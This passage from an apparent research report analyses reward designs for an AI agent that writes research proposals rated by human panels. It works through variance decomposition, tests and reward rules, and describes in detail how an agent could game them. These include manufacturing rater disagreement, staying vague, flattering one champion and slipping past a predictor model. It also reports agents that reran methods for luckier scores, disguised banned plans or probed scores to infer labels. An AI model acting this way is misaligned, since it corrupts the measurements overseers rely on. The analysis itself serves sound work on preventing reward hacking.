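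Having raters score the same proposals twice shows how much of the spread in scores comes from individual raters being inconsistent. Suppose four raters score a clear proposal and a vague one, then score both again two weeks later without seeing their first scores. Both proposals get 9, 9, 2 and 2 the first time, so they earn the same reward.

| Proposal | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Variance between raters | Variance within raters | Total variance |
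|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9, 9 | 9, 7 | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 9.25 | 0.50 | 9.75 |
| Vague | 9, 3 | 9, 8 | 2, 8 | 2, 3 | 4.63 | 4.63 | 9.25 |

Write xᵢⱼ for rater i's score on reading j, mᵢ for that rater's average, m for the overall mean, n for the number of raters and k for the number of readings. The total variance then splits exactly into two parts:

(1/nk) ΣΣ(xᵢⱼ − m)² = (1/n) Σ(mᵢ − m)² + (1/nk) ΣΣ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)².

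The first part measures differences between raters, and the second measures inconsistency within a rater. For the clear proposal, the raters' averages are 9, 8, 3 and 2, which differ from the overall mean of 5.5 by 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. The squares of these differences add up to 37, so the first part is 37/4 = 9.25. Raters 2 and 3 each gave one score a point above their own average and one a point below, so the second part is 4/8 = 0.5. Differences between raters therefore account for 9.25 of the total 9.75, or 95%.

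For the vague proposal the figure is 50%, which is still too high, because the second scores have no correlation with the first. The average of two noisy scores still contains half the noise variance of a single score. To remove it, take half the squared difference between each rater's two scores and average the results over the raters. This estimates the noise variance, which is 1 for the clear proposal and 9.25 for the vague one. Then calculate the variance of the four averages, dividing by 3 instead of 4, and subtract half the noise variance:

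12.33 − 0.50 = 11.83 for the clear proposal, and 6.17 − 4.63 = 1.54 for the vague one.

Stable differences between raters account for 92% (11.83/12.83) of the variance in a single score for the clear proposal, but only 14% (1.54/10.79) for the vague one.

Four raters are too few to trust this result for one proposal, so a designer would have to pool results from many proposals. If a proposal was picked because of its first scores, the designer should also use two new readings, because proposals chosen for widely spread scores will usually show less spread the next time, even if they are clear.

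The example also can't show whether Rater 1 liked the clear proposal or rates everything generously. Chew and colleagues separate a rater's general tendencies from that rater's view of a particular item, which requires ratings of many items. They applied part of their framework to four people's judgments of whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. Departures from the consensus varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between people (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22).

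Annotators are normally somewhat inconsistent with themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people labeled contentious texts twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the same annotator's scores five months apart had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different annotators.

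Not every changed score is noise. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The annotators had apparently moved towards a shared understanding of the task.

### Why stable disagreement can still be empty

If raters give the same scores twice, carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement, but the proposal may still be empty. A sociologist who admired Eriksson's equation might well admire it again two weeks later, and a mathematician who ignored it might ignore it again. A rater who saw only one meaning in an ambiguous sentence may see the same one next time, or remember the earlier score. A researcher whose work was insulted in a provocative opening will probably still be annoyed. In all of these cases, the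 variance would lie between raters, as it would in a serious scientific dispute.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is probably subjective if raters disagree with one another but stay consistent with their own earlier labels, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no clear relationship with the raters' consistency or agreement (p = 0.26). The two researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, scoring between 0.02 and 0.47 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment was small and its labels were unreliable, so it doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't justify a designer treating stable disagreement as substantive either.

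Raters' written reasons are probably better evidence. If supporters and critics name the same assumption and disagree about whether it holds, the dispute is likely to be about the research.

### Writing for one champion

On a panel of five similar raters, each would give the panel's highest score about 20% of the time. A generous rater would do so more often, so each rater's record on the agent's proposals should be compared with their own record on human proposals. Suppose one rater gives the highest score to 30% of human proposals but 70% of the agent's latest hundred. Chance would rarely move the rate more than about nine percentage points from 30%.

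Comparing vocabulary needs a similar control. Any proposal about reading a network's internals will share words with the papers of a rater who studies them, so the designer should check whether the proposal resembles that rater's papers more than other papers on the same subject.

A new rater from the same speciality would help show whether the agent's ideas appeal to specialists in general or just to one person. If the agent has learned one person's taste, the new rater should like the ideas much less than that person did.

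### Predicting a split panel

An agent in training can write far more proposals than experts can read, so a designer might use a model to predict which ones would divide them. A predicted mean and standard deviation aren't enough for this, because they can't distinguish two opposed camps from scores spread broadly around the middle. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, predict the whole distribution:

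1. A language model reads a prompt and a response and converts them into a list of numbers.
2. A small network starts from random noise and, guided by that list, refines it in ten steps into scores for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness.
3. The network does this from 32 random starting points. The 32 results form a distribution, which can have one peak, two or more.

Wang's team compared the model's predictions with repeated human ratings of chat responses on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a simple baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02. The team also used two other measures, on which the model did better than the baseline for helpfulness but slightly worse for correctness.

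The model predicted separate peaks of helpfulness for 37.6% of responses on which the human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those on which they differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. It therefore predicted separate peaks more often when raters disagreed more, but it raised many false alarms and missed more than a third of the most divided responses. Human ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5% of all responses, and on only about 53% of those for which the model predicted separate peaks. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since a few ratings can miss a real split.

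A designer could use such a model to choose which proposals experts should read first, though it would need retraining on ratings of research. Its predictions wouldn't show why a panel would split. The team also didn't reward disagreement, since they averaged the predicted scores when they used the model to train another one.

### How an agent could learn to pass

If the agent loses reward for failing one of these tests, training will favour whatever passes, which might be better research or controversy that the test doesn't detect. Neither outcome requires the agent to be aware of the test, just as earning rewards for a blank template didn't require Salimi's idea generator to understand its judge.

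A penalty for scores at both ends of the scale would favour proposals that get 9, 7, 4 and 2 over those that get 9, 9, 2 and 2. The standard deviation falls only from 3.5 to 2.7, so the agent keeps most of its bonus for disagreement. If the designer requires that raters' research camps not predict their scores, the agent can divide raters over something the designer never recorded, such as their taste for theory. If proposals are rewritten in neutral language, the agent can move the provocation from the wording into the plan, which the rewriter has to preserve.

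Tests for ambiguity have similar gaps. An agent could open with one clear sentence that every rater copies as the main claim, while leaving it unclear what result would count as success. A memorable slogan could make scores more stable by reminding raters of their first reaction. If the agent answers the clarifying questions itself and loses its bonus when the disagreement disappears, it has a reason to give answers that leave both readings possible. An agent that writes for one champion could alternate between two or three and use synonyms for their favourite terms. If the test is a model that predicts split panels, the agent can look for proposals that split the experts without the model predicting it. Wang and colleagues warn that training against their model without human oversight may encourage reward hacking.

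Several tests together are harder to pass than one, because a trick that gets an agent past one test may not get it past another. For example, if the agent moves a provocation into the plan, raters' scores might become easier to predict from their camps.

Keeping the tests out of the reward also helps, but a designer who discards every training run that fails and starts again is still selecting for runs that pass. If a test misses 20% of controversy-seeking agents, every run produces such an agent, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten runs passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

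## Reward designs that limit controversy-seeking

Tests can catch an agent that divides its raters to no purpose, but they don't remove its incentive to do so. A designer can also change how the raters' scores are converted into a reward. The reward should not favor manufactured disagreement, which the agent produces without improving the research, and it should still let sound but contested proposals through. The plain mean meets the first requirement well but the second badly. Nobody appears to have compared the designs below on an agent that writes research proposals, so many of the assessments rest on arithmetic and on evidence from other tasks.

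### A small bonus with a floor

The simplest fix is to keep the variance bonus small and give no reward to a proposal whose mean score is below a floor. In the worked example with five raters, the usable range of λ was about 0.35 to 0.5. With λ = 0.4 and a floor of 5, the contested proposal earns 7.16, the solid one earns 7.00, and the provocation earns nothing.

An agent can still raise its reward slightly by manufacturing disagreement. Suppose its honest proposal would get a 6 from all five raters, and a provocative opening changes the scores to 8, 8, 6, 4 and 4. The mean stays at 6, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.79, which raises the reward from 6 to 6.72. With that spread, the opening would reduce the reward only if it lowered the mean by more than about 0.7 points.

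The floor also lets critics veto a proposal. If the three raters who disliked the contested proposal gave it 1s instead of 4, 4 and 3, its mean would drop to 4.4 and it would earn nothing. Ignoring the lowest score before applying the floor would let it pass, but the provocation would pass too, with a mean of 5.5.

### Champions with few votes and a record

Golden tickets limit how often a reviewer can overrule the panel, and the same limit works on an agent. Suppose the agent writes 100 proposals and each of five raters may champion one. A championed proposal earns 10, and the rest earn their mean scores. If all 100 are provocations like the one in the worked example, the average reward is at most 4.87, compared with 10 under the unlimited champion rule. The average is at least 7 if all 100 are solid.

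The agent could still win all five votes by including five provocations among 95 solid proposals, and five contested proposals would earn it just as much. But a rater with one vote has to choose between a provocation and a contested proposal, whereas a rater who scores each proposal separately can give both a 10.

Feliciani warns that personal preferences and biases may influence how reviewers use a wildcard, and that some reviewers won't want to risk their reputation by backing a project alone. Asking reviewers for written reasons should reduce the bias, but it probably increases the reputational risk. The agent can also include ready-made reasons in its proposal for a supportive reviewer to use.

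Scoring champions on results is a better check. Before the experiment, the champion names the assumption that critics reject, says what result would support it, and estimates the probability of that result. A common penalty for such forecasts is the squared error. If the result occurs 30% of the time, a champion who always says 90% has an average penalty of 0.57, and one who always says 30% has an average penalty of 0.21.

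Used alone, this penalty would push champions towards safe proposals, because near-certain results are the easiest to forecast. The designer can avoid that by subtracting the champion's penalty from the critics' penalty on the same proposal. If the true probability is 30% and the critics say 10%, their penalty averages 0.25. A champion who says 30% then gains 0.04 on average, and one who says 90% loses 0.32. On a safe proposal where everyone says 95%, nobody gains. Champions therefore do best by finding proposals on which the panel is wrong.

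If the reward design gives less weight to votes from champions with poor records, flattering a gullible rater will eventually stop increasing an agent's reward. That could take a long time, because each champion casts few votes and a conceptual proposal may never produce a result to judge a vote by.

### Cleaning up the proposal before scoring

Raters can remove some manufactured disagreement by agreeing on what a proposal claims before they score it. Another model rewrites the proposal neutrally, each rater writes down what the proposal claims, and scoring starts only when the raters' versions match. In the worked example, an agent under the champion rule gained 1.7 points by writing vaguely enough to raise the noise in the scores from 1.5 to 3. That gain disappears if agreeing on the claim brings the noise back to 1.5, but the agent keeps about 0.6 points if the noise only falls to 2.

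The agent should file a precise statement of its claim before the raters see the proposal, and the raters should receive that statement if they interpret the proposal differently. If the agent could decide what the proposal meant afterwards, it could write a vague one and then adopt whichever interpretation the raters liked best.

Contested proposals survive this cleaning-up, but so does an agent's habit of returning to one familiar dispute.

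TIGER scored quality separately from taste, and its quality penalties helped far more clearly than its neutral rewriting did. The same separation would work with a variance bonus. Raters would score each proposal's promise, and the bonus would apply to those scores. Other people would check quality, which could only lower the reward. Suppose the checkers give the solid and contested proposals 8 out of 10 and the provocation 3, and each point below 8 lowers the reward by half a point. At λ = 0.4 without a floor, the provocation's reward falls from 6.36 to 3.86.

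Even with the penalties, a large λ is unsafe, because when λ is above 0.5, a critic's lower score can still raise the reward. The penalties also depend on narrow questions. Checkers should ask whether the citations are accurate, whether the experiment could distinguish the competing claims and whether the budget covers the experiment. If they ask whether a proposal is sound, critics of the contested proposal will say that its main assumption is false, and the penalty will again give it a low reward.

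### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it. Their method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people chose another one.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes if Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. Suppose also that people know these two rates and consider both cases equally likely before consulting their own memory.

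By Bayes' rule, someone who says yes then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone who says no puts the chance at 20% and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. Since 60% say yes and 40% say no, the average prediction is 73.2%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
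| Yes | 60% | 73.2% | −13.2 points |
| No | 40% | 26.8% | +13.2 points |

The method selects "No", which is correct. It works because people who know about Harrisburg expect others to make the common mistake, while people who make the mistake overestimate how many others agree with them.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items with known answers, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

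The art results look the most relevant to contested proposals. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method cut the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for panel decisions on scientific merit, but their art test was about market price, which someone can look up.

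A proposal's promise is harder to judge this way, because the minority may not know any fact that the majority lacks. Suppose 40% of a field trusts methods for reading a network's internals, and everyone knows this. If raters predict 40% support for a proposal based on those methods and it gets 40%, neither answer is more popular than predicted. If they had predicted 20%, the proposal would win, but only because they had misjudged their colleagues.

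Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, say that the surprisingly popular method can't be applied directly to peer review. It needs many raters and an objective truth, and careful, fully informed reviewers may still rate a paper differently. It can also give odd verdicts, such as rejecting a paper with 85% support because raters predicted 90%.

An agent could exploit this too. Opening a proposal with "Most of the field will reject this" might lower raters' predictions of support without losing the two in five who like it, so actual support would exceed the predictions. Raters could also cheat by predicting little support for their own favourite. To discourage that, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that rewards accurate predictions and also scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its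 predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, the answer score is about 0.4 for "no" and −0.2 for "yes".

Lu and Kong use the predictions differently. They take the share of reviewers who would accept a paper, subtract the share that the predictions imply was expected, and adjust for how noisy the reviews are. If reviewers know that long proofs impress their colleagues, they predict more acceptances for a paper with a long proof, and the formula removes that advantage. It might also remove the advantage an agent gains from an irrelevant equation. But it assumes that reviewers reason perfectly and account for the bias when they make their predictions. It also still targets an average, the share of well-informed, careful reviewers who would accept the paper, so it doesn't help with a proposal that splits even those reviewers.

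### Paying raters for honesty

Peer prediction rewards raters for scores that help predict other raters' scores, so it doesn't require knowing which score is correct. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) describes a scheme in which a reviewer predicts a colleague's score, sees a third reviewer's score, and updates the prediction. The third reviewer gets a larger reward if the update makes the prediction more accurate.

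Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that Carol will score a proposal highly. After seeing that Ann scored it highly, he raises his estimate to 80%. If Carol does score it highly, Ann earns ln(0.8) − ln(0.5) = 0.47. If she doesn't, Ann loses 0.92. If Ben's 80% estimate is accurate, Ann gains 0.19 on average. If Ann scored at random, her score would tell Ben nothing about Carol's, and her expected reward would be zero. Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that honest, careful reviewing earns the highest expected reward as long as the other reviewers do the same.

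This should reduce careless and strategic scoring, and so some of the noise that the champion rule rewards. But the payments go to the raters and don't change how the agent is rewarded, so the agent still gets its bonus when two raters honestly give a provocation a 10 and three honestly give it a 1. Srinivasan and Morgenstern also stress that reviewers predict one another's scores, not a paper's impact.

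Peer prediction can reward a model's own answers too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores an answer by how much it helps a second model predict other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. The basic proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied enough group can approximately make up for differences in those beliefs.

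This reward design is promising for questions that have a correct answer. However, an original proposal may receive little reward, because it may provide little information about what other models would propose.

### Disagreement as a reason to look closer

All these designs still turn scores into a reward. A more thorough change is to train the agent on a conventional reward, such as the mean score less quality penalties, and to use disagreement only after the proposals are written:

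1. Raters score a batch of proposals, and the mean scores go back to the agent as its reward.
2. The designer picks some of the proposals with widely spread scores and a mean above a floor.
3. The raters discuss these and try to name the assumption they disagree about.
4. If a cheap experiment could test that assumption, someone runs it.
5. The panel decides whether to fund the full project.

Because the spread in ratings isn't part of the reward, training doesn't teach the agent to widen it. A contested proposal also needs only to merit a closer look, not to outscore the solid one.

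A closer look can be worth a lot. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and will produce $250,000 of value if a disputed assumption holds, and nothing otherwise. Two raters think there is an 80% chance that it holds and three think 10%, for an average of 38%. Funding the project straight away would lose $5,000 on average. A $5,000 pilot that settled the question first would bring an average gain of

0.38 × ($250,000 − $100,000) − $5,000 = $52,000.

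Both the critics and the enthusiasts should support the pilot. Even at 10%, the critics' expected gain is $10,000, while the enthusiasts would expect $115,000 with the pilot and $100,000 without it. A real pilot would be less conclusive, and some disputes have no cheap test.

There is some evidence that running quick tests before full experiments helps. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Agents that chose their own steps ran quick tests first and did better than agents on a fixed schedule, which rushed into full experiments. This comparison comes from development runs that the team didn't validate at full scale. Many ideas that had sounded principled turned out not to work.

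Even without training, selecting an agent's most divisive proposals can favor provocations. Suppose 5% of its proposals are contested but sound, 2% are accidental provocations, and the provocations always have the widest spread in ratings. If the designer picks the five most divisive proposals out of 100, two are provocations and three are sound. Out of 1,000, all five are provocations. Choosing at random from all proposals above a certain spread would be safer. In the batch of 1,000, if the threshold admitted only these two kinds of proposal, an average of about 3.6 of the five chosen would be sound. Requiring a minimum mean rating would remove many of the provocations before the draw.

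If the designer later fine-tunes the agent on the selected proposals, as El and Zou did with their winning texts, then selection also trains the agent. The designer therefore has to keep those proposals out of the training data unless results have shown that they were good.

The larger weakness is that an agent trained on the mean rating learns to write the solid proposal, which averages 7, and to avoid the contested one, which averages 6. After enough training, there may be no contested proposals left to discuss. The designer could stop training early or use an earlier copy of the agent to write some of the proposals. The earlier copy seems the better option because it hasn't been trained to avoid disputes.

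### Measured results instead of opinions

Where an experiment can settle how good an idea is, raters don't need to guess. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents that work this way. Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tries to reduce one of ten alignment failures in a small model. An agent goes through these steps repeatedly for up to 48 hours:

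1. It reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the team's results, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it can't change after seeing the result.
3. Monitoring models check that the code matches the paper and uses no benchmark data or stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
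5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

c = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90%, 50% and 20% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 45%. If any share is zero or negative, the score is zero. Uneven performance therefore lowers the score, whereas the variance bonus rewards uneven ratings. The program also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

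The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the top method for each beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked under Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after a test. The agents outperformed the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

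The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise too high. The champion rule has the same problem, but with raters instead of measurements.

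Some of the agents tried to exploit the noise. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. In other flagged attempts, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan, but neither tactic worked. None of the methods the team reported came from a flagged attempt.

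Measured rewards stop an agent from profiting by dividing people, but the agent can still exploit the measurement. In their earlier project, Wen and colleagues saw more inventive hacks, which none of them had predicted. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, compared with 23% for the researchers' best attempt, but one of the leading methods brought no clear improvement on a production model.

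### What measurement leaves out

In Chen's system, a method that works rises on the leaderboard even if the idea is unpopular and has no advocate. But the agents mostly used approaches the literature favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team accepted only methods that a judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

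Training an agent on measured results can narrow its ideas further. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code and runs them. Training a model with the results as its reward improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. A search that showed models the earlier results, without retraining them, worked better. When the task was to train a small model to solve maths problems, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution in a Stanford course (68.8%). When the task was to speed up training, it cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

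Measurement also requires human judgement, but at an earlier stage. Someone has to decide which failures matter and which benchmarks represent them, and there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They didn't test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks, and they checked general ability only in maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

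Bowkis and colleagues warn that even without sabotage, unnoticed errors could wrongly convince developers that a model is safe. A proposal arguing that the standard benchmarks measure the wrong thing can't be scored on those benchmarks, and it may be the kind of contested proposal that needs a panel.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that raters are mostly honest and that the designer applies each rule as described. The bridging rule is there for comparison.

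| Design | Does manufactured disagreement still pay? | Does a contested but sound proposal get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Small λ with a floor on the mean | A little | Sometimes, but harsh critics can veto it |
| Scarce champion votes | Only for the few proposals that win a vote | Yes, if it is one rater's favourite |
| Champions who give reasons and build a record | Less over time, if results arrive | Yes, if a champion will stake a forecast on it |
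| Neutral rewriting and an agreed claim | Much less for vague or provocative wording, but still for familiar disputes | Yes, if the reward favours it and the rewrite keeps its substance |
| Quality penalties separate from taste | Less, if the checkers are independent | Yes, if the quality questions are narrow and the taste reward favours it |
| Surprisingly popular answers | Yes, if the agent can make a proposal look less popular than it is | Only if support exceeds predictions |
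| Peer prediction for raters | Yes, because honest raters can still be divided | No change from the underlying reward |
| Bridging rule | Not directly | Rarely |
| Conventional reward, with disagreement used to choose what to discuss or test | Not in training, but selection still favours it somewhat | Yes, if the agent still writes such proposals |
| Measured results | No, but exploiting the measurement can | Yes, if an experiment can test it and the agent still proposes it |
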